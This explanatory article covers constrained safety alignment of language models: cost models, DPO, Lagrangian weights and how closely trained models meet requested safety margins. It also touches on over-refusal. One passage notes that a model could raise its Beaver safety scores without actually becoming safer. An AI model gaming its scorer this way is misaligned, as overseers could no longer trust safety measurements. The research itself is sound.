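# How closely aligned language models meet a requested safety threshold, on average and for each response

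## What does it mean to request a level of safety?

Safety alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model so that its responses do less harm. It usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches the model to follow instructions. Developers also want the model to be helpful, which often conflicts with safety, since a model that declines every question is harmless but useless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a refusal is safer but less helpful than a full, well-organised answer.

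Constrained alignment is one way to handle the conflict. The developer sets a minimum improvement in safety and trains the model to be as helpful as possible while achieving at least that improvement. Because the request is a number, the developer can check afterwards whether the trained model met it. The model's average improvement can be above or below the requested number. Even if the average meets the request, some responses can still be unsafe.

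### Policy, reward and safety score

Researchers treat a language model as a policy π, which gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(·|x) over possible responses y. They measure improvement relative to the reference model π_ref, which is the policy before safety alignment.

Helpfulness and harm have no natural unit, so developers learn a score for each from human comparisons. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links these choices to a hidden score r:

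$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A neural network fitted to many such choices gives the reward, a score for how helpful a response is. Under this model, a gap of one point means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of five points raises that chance above 99%. The formula uses only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change any predicted choice.

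Harm needs a separate score. Some earlier methods trained separate models for different properties of a response, but Dai and colleagues note that developers then had to set the weights between the scores by hand. Most studies of constrained alignment use a cost model, which is a learned score for harm on which the developer sets a limit. The cost model comes from Safe RLHF, the method that Dai and colleagues built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their raters ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Splitting the question made raters agree with one another more often, 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. *PKU-SafeRLHF*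 (2024) also reports that models trained on the two separate preferences clearly outperformed models trained on one.

From the harm rankings and the safety labels, Dai and colleagues fitted a cost model C by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l))\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\,C(x,y_w))+\log\sigma(s_l\,C(x,y_l))\big]$$

Here y_w is the more harmful response of the pair, y_l is the less harmful one, and the label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the less harmful one. The second pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, as if raters had also compared each response with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is zero. This makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe, which a model fitted only to rankings would lack.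 The safety score is the cost with its sign reversed, g = −C, so that higher is safer.

The score is a learned cost model's estimate. In the first of three training rounds, the cost model ranked 74.47% of test pairs the same way the raters did and put 95.62% of responses on the correct side of zero. A version trained on data from all three rounds ranked 70.44% of pairs as the raters did and put 85.83% of responses on the correct side. A reported five-point rise in a language model's safety is therefore a change in the cost model's scores, and it reflects actual harm only as well as those scores do.

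### The shared test-bed

Most studies of constrained alignment use the same materials, nearly all from the Safe RLHF project. The reference model is Alpaca-7b-reproduced, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gives both harmless and harmful responses, which leaves room to observe an improvement. Human labellers flagged 53.08% of its responses to the study's evaluation prompts as harmful. The reward comes from Beaver-7b-v1.0-reward, and the safety score is the output of Beaver-7b-v1.0-cost with its sign flipped. The prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training and 3,000 test entries. Each entry holds a prompt, two responses, and human judgements of which response is safer and which is more helpful.

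*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) both use exactly this combination, so their safety improvements are in the same units. Both studies use the Beaver models to guide training and to score the result. This directly tests whether training delivers what the developer requested, but it cannot reveal whether a language model has learned to get better scores from the Beaver models without becoming safer.

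Nearly all the measurements in this field also come from small models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test larger ones, and Zhang and colleagues leave them to future work.

### The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation

A reward model is accurate only for responses that resemble those it learned from. A policy that chases the reward without restraint drifts away from them, and it may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, developers guard against both by subtracting a penalty for distance from the reference model. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

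$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further the trained model can move from the reference model to increase its reward. Huang and colleagues, in their experiments with the Beaver scores, and Zhang and colleagues both set β to 0.1.

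Reinforcement learning can maximise the reward minus this penalty, but it requires sampling from the model throughout training and is often unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids it by training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Their derivation starts from the known form of the ideal policy for a given reward, which is the reference model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

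$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing beyond the probabilities that the two models assign to the preferred response y₊ and the rejected response y₋:

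$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss does not include a safety limit. Constrained methods add safety by relabeling the pairs according to a combined score, the reward plus a weighted safety score, and then running DPO as usual.

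### The constrained problem

With these parts in place, the request takes the form that Huang and colleagues gave it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] \;\ge\; b$$

E_π is the mean over prompts and over π's responses to them. The requested margin, b, is how much higher the developer asks the mean safety score to be than the reference model's.

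Other authors state the limit as an absolute threshold. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, required the mean cost to stay below a fixed value. In terms of the safety score, such a limit reads E_π[g] ≥ b̄, and the conversion is

$$\bar b = b + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]$$

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a Llama-2-7B model had a mean cost of 10.63 after supervised fine-tuning, or a mean safety score of −10.63. Limiting the mean cost to zero is therefore the same as requesting a safety margin of 10.63 over that model. For a model whose mean cost is already close to zero, the same limit corresponds to a margin of almost zero.

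The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but Huang and colleagues prefer the margin. It specifies the improvement directly and lets a developer work from preference data alone, without reward and safety models. It also avoids a problem with Bradley-Terry scores, which are defined only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt raises the means of the trained and reference models equally, so the margin stays the same, but it would shift a score measured against an absolute threshold.

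That last argument is weaker for the Beaver cost model, whose safety labels tie zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so an absolute threshold carries information that a margin lacks. If a developer requested and obtained a margin of 5 from the model of Liu and colleagues, the mean safety score would rise to −5.63, which is still on the unsafe side.

### Measuring the realised improvement

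The realised improvement is the trained model's gain in mean safety score on held-out prompts. Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both measure it by generating two responses to each prompt in the test split, scoring them with the cost model, averaging the scores, and subtracting the reference model's average. They report the result with a 95% confidence interval. Huang and colleagues computed theirs by bootstrapping, which means they redrew the data at random 1,000 times and recorded how much the average moved.

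Zhang and colleagues count a request as satisfied when the realised improvement on the test split is at least b. A stricter standard would require the whole interval around that estimate to be at least b. One of their models, trained for a margin of 5, reached 5.758 with an interval from 5.037 to 6.479, which meets both standards. Another, trained for a margin of 7, reached 7.141 with an interval from 6.442 to 7.840. It satisfies the request by their definition, but the data are also compatible with a slight shortfall. These intervals reflect only chance in the evaluation of one trained model, and a second training run with the same request might give a different result.

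Such results are usually plotted with the requested margin on the horizontal axis, the realised improvement on the vertical axis and a diagonal line where the two are equal. A point on the diagonal represents a model that improved by exactly the requested margin. A point below it is an undershoot, which breaks the constraint, and a point above it is an overshoot, which satisfies it. The vertical distance to the line is the size of the miss. The plot by Zhang and colleagues covers margins from 3 to 9 and labels the horizontal axis "Expected Safety Improvements". "Expected" here means requested, not a mathematical expectation over responses or a forecast of the model's improvement.

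Overshoot satisfies the constraint but usually reduces helpfulness. Every policy that meets a margin of 8 also meets a margin of 7, so the best policy for 7 scores at least as high on reward minus KL penalty as the best policy for 8, and normally higher. But if training for helpfulness alone would already raise safety past b, the constraint does not bind, and the model exceeds b without reducing helpfulness.

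Liu and colleagues give an example of how making a model safer than requested can reduce its reward. With a limit of zero on the mean cost, one of their models had a mean cost of −0.58 and a mean reward of 4.26. Another, trained with a heavier weight on safety, had a mean cost of −9.47 and a mean reward of 2.90. Both satisfied the limit, but the second model's mean reward was 1.36 points lower.

Across a range of requests, helpfulness does not always fall as safety rises. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that fixes the safety weight before training. When they raised the requested safety margin from 7 to 8, the improvement in safety rose from 6.495 to 9.287 and the improvement in helpfulness fell from 6.933 to 4.386. But between margins of 3 and 6, both improvements grew, from 0.352 to 5.234 for safety and from 7.325 to 8.425 for helpfulness. Both can grow together because trained models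 are not ideal solutions.

### Limits on the average, on each prompt and on each response

Everything so far concerns how near the mean lands to the request. What the limit applies to is a separate matter, and there are three levels. A constraint on the average, also called a constraint in expectation, limits the mean over all prompts and responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[g(x,y)] \ge \bar b$$

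A per-prompt constraint limits the mean over the responses to each single prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[g(x,y)] \ge \bar b \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

A per-response constraint leaves no averaging at all:

$$g(x,y) \ge \bar b \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ that } \pi \text{ can give}$$

If the threshold is the same for all three limits, a policy that meets the per-response limit also meets the per-prompt limit, and a policy that meets the per-prompt limit also meets the limit on the average. The reverse does not hold. Suppose the threshold is a minimum safety score of zero, and a model gives two equally likely responses to each of two equally common prompts. The responses score 10 and −2 on the first prompt, and 3 and −5 on the second. The overall mean is 1.5, which meets the limit on the average, but the second prompt's mean is −1,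 which fails the per-prompt limit. The first prompt meets the per-prompt limit with a mean of 4, even though the response that scores −2 fails the per-response limit.

Dai and colleagues first gave Safe RLHF the strictest goal, a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They then replaced it with a limit on the mean cost, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that all possible responses are safe. An adjustable constant in the new limit sets how far below zero the mean must fall, which gives the developer indirect control over how often harmful responses occur. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that, even for this weaker goal, the method has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy the constraint.

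Most later constrained methods still set the limit on the average. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, object that the average can look acceptable while the model violates the limit by a wide margin on prompts that are difficult or of a kind rare in the training data. Their alternative sets a minimum probability of refusal for each unsafe prompt, and a maximum for each safe prompt so that the model does not refuse everything. This limits each prompt separately, but it constrains the probability of refusal instead of the mean safety score used in the formula above.

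A method can therefore come close to the requested safety level on average and still produce unsafe responses. The first of Liu and colleagues' two models had a mean cost of −0.58, very close to the limit of zero, but the costs of its individual responses had a spread of ±16.70 around that mean. If that figure is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly symmetric about the mean, nearly half of the responses are unsafe, with costs above zero.

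## How does the request become a weight in training?

A constrained method trains on the reward plus a safety score weighted by λ, so it must first convert the requested margin b into a value of λ. The right value depends on b, on β and on the responses the reference model already gives.

### The Lagrangian

Let J(π) be the quantity to maximise, the mean reward minus the KL penalty. The Lagrangian adds the amount by which a policy exceeds the request, multiplied by λ:

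$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

A policy loses λ for each point it falls below the requested threshold and gains λ for each point above it. When λ = 0, the request has no effect.

The dual function D(λ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given λ. For a policy that meets the request, the added term is zero or positive, so D(λ) is an upper bound on the best J among those policies for every λ. The best λ gives the lowest bound.

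Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals the best achievable value. Boyd and Vandenberghe explain in *Convex Optimization* that this holds for a convex problem if some candidate satisfies the constraint with room to spare. This condition is called strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, and here it requires a policy whose improvement is strictly greater than b. When π can be any distribution over responses, the problem is convex because the mean safety score is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL divergence is convex in them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same problem is not convex in the weights of a neural network, where a gap can remain between the bound and the best value.

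### The tilted policy

Once λ is fixed, no constraint remains, and the best policy can be found separately for each prompt. The terms E_ref[g] and b are constants, so they do not affect which policy is best. What matters is the combined score r + λg, and the ideal solution has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with the combined score in place of the reward:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda g(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda g(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

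This is the tilted policy. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that it is the best one by taking the logarithm of this formula and substituting it into the KL divergence between π_λ and any other distribution q over responses to the prompt. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r+\lambda g] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

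The developer wants to maximise the left side for this prompt. On the right, the first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero when q equals π_λ and negative otherwise. The tilted policy π_λ is therefore the only maximiser, and the maximum is β log Z_λ(x).

The formula changes the log-odds between two responses to the same prompt by the difference in their combined scores divided by β. With β = 0.1, the value in most of the experiments with the Beaver scores, an advantage of one point multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. It only reweights responses the reference model can already produce, and it never reduces the probability of any of them to zero, however unsafe they are.

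### The dual function, its slope and its curvature

Averaging the maximum over prompts and restoring the constants gives the dual function in closed form:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] + b\big)$$

Huang and colleagues put the constants inside the exponential, so D(λ) is β times the mean, over prompts, of the log of the mean exponentiated score. Either form replaces a search over all possible policies with a search over one number, λ.

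The slope of D shows where to look. Differentiating β log Z_λ(x) with respect to λ brings down a factor g/β from the exponent, and the β cancels:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\beta\log Z_\lambda(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[g\,e^{(r+\lambda g)/\beta}\big]}{Z_\lambda(x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot|x)}[g]$$

The ratio in the middle is the mean safety score under the tilted policy. Averaging over prompts and subtracting the constants gives

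$$D'(\lambda) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]}_{\text{predicted improvement}} - \; b$$

The tilted policy falls short of the request when the slope is negative and exceeds it when the slope is positive. The middle ratio contains only averages over the reference model's responses, so a developer can estimate the slope at any λ before training.

Differentiating once more gives the curvature:

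$$D''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot|x)}\big(g(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

Because b is a constant, the predicted improvement also rises with λ at this rate. A variance cannot be negative, so a larger λ never lowers the predicted improvement, and it strictly raises it unless, for almost every prompt, all the responses have the same safety score. The rate depends only on the variance among responses to the same prompt. Differences in average safety between prompts do not affect it, because λ can move probability between responses but not between prompts.

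*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies the general problem of maximising one learned score while keeping the mean of another above a threshold. It uses the same formula to limit how fast the improvement can rise as λ increases. This rate, the curvature, is at most 1/(4β) times the average, over prompts, of the squared gap between the highest and lowest constrained scores. The bound gives a safe step size for a search that moves λ against the slope. Chittepu and colleagues instead use binary search, which works because the slope never decreases as λ increases.

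### When the ideal solution meets the request exactly

The lowest point of D over λ ≥ 0 can occur in two places. If the tilted policy at λ = 0 already improves safety by at least b, the slope there is zero or positive. The slope never decreases, so the minimum is at zero and the request adds no weight. If that policy falls short, the slope at zero is negative, and D falls until the slope reaches zero at some positive λ*. There the predicted improvement equals b exactly. One equation covers both cases:

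$$\lambda^*\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\lambda^*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] - b\big) = 0$$

This is complementary slackness: either the weight is zero or the excess over the request is zero.

It remains to check that the tilted policy at λ* is the best policy that meets the request. For any policy π that meets it,

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; L(\pi,\lambda^*) \;\le\; L(\pi_{\lambda^*},\lambda^*) \;=\; J(\pi_{\lambda^*})$$

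The first step holds because the added term is not negative for such a policy, and the second because π_λ* maximises the Lagrangian. The last step follows from complementary slackness.

The ideal solution therefore never undershoots, and it overshoots only when λ* is zero, meaning the constraint does not bind. Any other miss occurs because training departs from the ideal, for example when λ is estimated from too few responses or the trained model differs from the tilted policy.

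Latham and Moharrami came close to the ideal in an experiment with about 74,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They treated the two responses in each entry as the only possible ones, so they could compute the tilted policy directly instead of training a language model. They also swapped the usual roles, maximising the safety score while requiring a mean helpfulness score of at least −0.6473. After 1,000 steps of the search for λ, mean helpfulness on the training prompts was −0.6479, which is 0.0006 below the limit. With the same λ, the mean on about 7,000 test pairs was −0.6287, which is 0.0186 above the limit. The gap was larger on the test pairs because λ had been chosen using the training prompts.

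The weight λ* also measures how quickly the best achievable J falls as b rises. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that the multiplier equals this rate where the best achievable value changes smoothly with the constraint, so raising b by a small amount lowers the best J by about λ* times that amount. A large λ* means that the last small gain in safety required a large loss of reward, a large move away from the reference model, or both.

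### A prompt with two responses

For example, suppose there is one prompt with two responses, the reference model assigns each probability 1/2, and β = 1. Response A is helpful but unsafe, with reward 2 and safety score −1. Response B is safe but useless, with reward 0 and safety score +1. The reference model's mean safety score is 0, so any other policy's mean safety score equals its improvement over the reference model.

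The combined scores are 2 − λ for A and λ for B. Under the tilted policy, the odds of B against A are therefore e^(2λ−2), and the mean safety score is

$$P(B) - P(A) = \frac{e^{\lambda-1}-e^{-(\lambda-1)}}{e^{\lambda-1}+e^{-(\lambda-1)}} = \tanh(\lambda-1)$$

The normalising factor is e·cosh(λ − 1), which gives

$$D(\lambda) = 1 + \log\cosh(\lambda-1) - \lambda b, \qquad D'(\lambda) = \tanh(\lambda-1) - b, \qquad D''(\lambda) = 1-\tanh^2(\lambda-1)$$

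Setting the slope to zero gives λ* = 1 + artanh(b). The table shows the result for several requests.

| Request b | λ | Probability of B | Mean safety score | Mean reward | J (reward minus KL penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.12 | −0.76 | 1.76 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 2.47 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.39 |

When the weight λ is 0, training rewards only helpfulness and makes the model less safe than the reference model, because the more helpful response is the unsafe one. Raising λ to 1 only brings safety back to the reference model's level, because the two responses then have equal combined scores and training favors neither. Even when the ideal policy exactly meets a request of 0.9, it still gives the unsafe response 5% of the time.

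The search for λ converges quickly in this example. The safety scores differ by 2, so Latham and Moharrami's limit on the curvature is 1, which permits a step size of 1. Each step then adds the current shortfall to λ. For a request of 0.5, λ starts at zero and moves to 1.26, 1.51, 1.54 and 1.547, close to the exact answer of 1.549.

An error in λ matters more at a request of 0.5 than at a request of 0.9. At 0.5 the curvature is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so an error of 0.1 in λ moves the mean safety score by about 0.075. At 0.9, B already has a probability of 95%, so little probability is left to shift. The curvature there is 0.19, and the same error moves the score by about 0.019.

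λ* should equal the rate at which the best J falls as the request rises. Raising the request from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the best J from 0.369 to 0.207, a loss of 0.162. Over that range λ* rises from 1.55 to 1.69, so the expected loss for an increase of 0.1 is between 0.155 and 0.169, which matches.

The ideal model can overshoot a request if the two rewards are swapped, so that the safe response is also the helpful one. The mean safety score is then tanh(λ + 1), which is 0.76 at λ = 0. A request of 0.5 therefore needs no weight, and the model exceeds it by 0.26 without losing any reward. A request of 0.9 is still binding and needs λ = 0.47.

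The swapped version also shows why λ must not be negative. Huang and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues' update rule omits this restriction. Without it, the search would end at λ = −0.45 for a request of 0.5. Training would then reward the model for harm until its improvement fell from 0.76 to 0.5, and its mean reward would also fall, from 1.76 to 1.5.

### The ceiling on requests

No policy can be safer on average than one that always gives the safest available response to each prompt. The ceiling on the requested margin follows directly:

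$$b_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{y}\, g(x,y)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]$$

Strict feasibility means that b < b_max, where the maximum is over responses the reference model can give. When the list of responses is finite, as Latham and Moharrami assume, we can check this by picking the highest-scoring response for each prompt.

The ceiling in the two-response example is 1. A request of exactly 1 has a solution, always giving B, but no finite λ produces it because tanh(λ − 1) approaches 1 but never reaches it. A request above 1 has no solution, and D falls without limit as λ grows. A search for λ would keep raising the weight until it reached whatever cap the developer had set.

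Below the ceiling, the room to spare limits how large λ* can be. Suppose some policy π̃ exceeds the request by ρ. Its Lagrangian at λ* is J(π̃) + λ*ρ, which cannot exceed D(λ*), and D(λ*) cannot exceed D(0). It follows that

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{D(0) - J(\tilde\pi)}{\rho}$$

Latham and Moharrami use this bound to set the range of the search. In the example, always giving B has a J of −0.69, and D(0) is 1.43. A request of 0.5 leaves room of 0.5, so the bound is 4.25, while a request of 0.9 leaves room of only 0.1, so the bound rises to 21.3. The actual weights are 1.55 and 2.47. The bound is therefore loose, but it guarantees that a finite search will find them.

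Chittepu and colleagues observed the steep rise in λ near the ceiling with Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. They left the model's parameters unchanged, sampled 20 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. Stated as minimum mean safety scores, limits of 2 and 3 needed no weight on cost, because selecting by reward alone already gave a mean of 3.503. A minimum of 4 needed λ = 0.605, 4.25 needed 1.662 and 4.5 needed 17.373. A minimum of 5 was infeasible.

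In those tests the mean was also 0.02 to 0.14 points above the minimum whenever λ was positive, although complementary slackness requires the two to be equal in the ideal solution. Keeping the best of 20 samples only approximates the tilted policy. It also lowers the maximum safety that can be reached, since the selected response can be no safer than the safest of the 20.

### From the weight to training labels

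With λ* known, the developer can relabel the response pairs by combined score and run DPO. Huang and colleagues draw each label at random, with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the difference in combined score:

$$P(y_1 \text{ labelled as preferred}) = \sigma\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0) + \lambda^*\big(g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_0)\big)\Big)$$

In the two-response example with a request of 0.5, the combined scores are 0.45 for A and 1.55 for B. B, the safe response, gets the preferred label in 75% of draws, compared with 12% at λ = 0. With enough labelled pairs, and a model flexible enough to represent any policy, the DPO solution is the tilted policy at λ*.

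The margin b affects training only through the weight λ*, since it does not appear in these labels or in the DPO loss. If the weight is wrong, the model is trained towards a different level of safety than the one requested, and the loss has no term that would correct the error.

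## How close do models come when the weight is fixed in advance?

The DPO loss can't correct a wrong weight, so one-shot methods, which train only once, need the right λ from the start. They compute it from the reference model's own responses. Huang and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 with two algorithms. MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualization) uses a reward model and a safety model. PeCAN, the preference-based version, needs only human comparisons.

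### MoCAN step by step

Huang and colleagues first sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7b-reproduced to each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the Beaver reward and safety score of every response. The mean of all 128,000 safety scores, ḡ, estimates the reference model's mean safety score.

With these scores stored, finding the slope of the dual function at any λ is simple arithmetic. Response i to prompt k receives the weight

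$$w_{ki}(\lambda) = \frac{\exp\big((r_{ki}+\lambda g_{ki})/\beta\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{128}\exp\big((r_{kj}+\lambda g_{kj})/\beta\big)}$$

and the estimated slope is

$$\hat D'(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{128} w_{ki}(\lambda)\,g_{ki} \;-\; \bar g \;-\; b$$

The weights make a finite sample approximate the tilted policy, so the double sum is the mean safety score that policy should reach.

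Projected gradient descent then moves λ against the slope with a step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda - \eta\,\hat D'(\lambda)\}$$

The projection takes the maximum with zero, which prevents a negative weight. In the experiments, the search started at λ = 1 and converged geometrically, so the remaining error shrank by a roughly constant factor at each step. The same stored scores work for every margin and every β, so a new request needs only a new search. About 600 prompts were enough for λ to settle when the margin was reasonably large, but λ tended to come out too large with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt.

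Huang and colleagues then labelled pairs of responses at random, with probabilities that depended on the combined score r + λg, and trained on them by DPO for three passes through the data. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### Predicted and realised margins

Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of eight requested margins between −1.4 and 5.4. The table compares the improvement predicted from the stored scores with the improvement on the test prompts.

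| λ | Predicted improvement | 95% interval of the realised improvement | Prediction relative to the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 | inside |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 | inside |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 | below |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 | inside |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 | below |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 | inside |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 | inside |
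| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 | at the upper edge |

A negative margin allows the model to become less safe than the reference model. Even the requested margin of −1.4 needed a positive weight, so, judging by the stored scores, training for helpfulness alone would have lowered safety by more than 1.4 points.

Six of the eight intervals contain the prediction, although the one for 5.39 does so only at its upper edge. The intervals for 1.20 and 3.47 lie wholly above the prediction, so those two models overshot. Huang and colleagues don't give point estimates, but the midpoints of the intervals, a rough substitute, range from about 0.2 below the prediction to about 0.4 above it. The intervals are 0.4 to 0.7 wide, so the test could not have detected misses much smaller than that.

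A model whose interval contains the prediction may still fall short of the request. Judged by the midpoints, four of the eight models fell slightly short, including the three with the largest requests. Only the two that overshot meet the stricter standard that the whole interval be at or above the request. Huang and colleagues describe the constraints as "nearly satisfied".

A small error in λ would shift the predicted improvement nearly six times as much at a moderate request as at the largest one. In the table, raising λ from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 1.62 points, or about 6.5 points per unit of λ, while raising it from 1.25 to 2.00 adds only 0.85 points, or about 1.1 per unit.

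Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4-turbo to compare each model's responses with the reference model's, as a check that did not depend on the Beaver models. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN had the highest safety win rate of the methods they compared, which included Safe RLHF and models trained by DPO on a single preference. This is evidence that the models became safer, but it cannot confirm that any model reached its requested margin, because a win rate cannot be converted into safety score points.

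### What the prediction assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that if MoCAN's learned safety score differs from the true one, the true improvement can fall below b by at most an amount proportional to the typical size of the error. This limit grows as the new policy moves further from the reference model, because the error is measured on the reference model's responses. The proof applies to the exact tilted policy and doesn't account for errors made in training a network to match it.

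Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) later questioned that step in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They point out that one-shot methods find λ by assuming the ideal policy, which a large neural network may be unable to represent or reach. In their account, a one-shot method updates λ repeatedly without updating a language model in between, so the search uses no information about how a trained model behaves. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not retest MoCAN.

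Zhang and colleagues had similarly objected in 2025 that methods fixing λ without iterating do not find the best policy a language model's parameters can represent. The close agreement reported in 2024 comes from one set of eight training runs, so it does not show how accurate one-shot training is in general.

### The cost of one-shot training

Fixing λ in advance is attractive mainly because each request needs only one training run. Huang and colleagues aligned each model in about 15 hours on one NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. Methods that update λ during training have to keep adjusting the language model and generate a large batch of new responses for each update.

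The amount of time saved is less certain. Huang and colleagues put it at 25% or more compared with an earlier constrained method, which had a reported running time of 20 hours on an A100, a more powerful processor. They estimated 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, but extrapolated this from the 20-hour figure because Dai and colleagues did not report a running time. None of these comparisons used the same hardware and data for both methods.

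For each new margin, the developer can find λ with a quick search but must then train another model. The eight models in the table took 15 hours each, or about 120 hours in total.

### PeCAN: replacing the score models with trained models

MoCAN requires a reward model and a safety model, which a developer may not have. PeCAN instead uses the connection behind DPO, that a model trained on preferences implicitly contains a score. Huang and colleagues first trained two models from the same reference model by DPO, π_r on the helpfulness comparisons and π_g on the safety comparisons. They call these pre-aligned models. The implied scores of a response are

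$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad \hat g(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_g(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$
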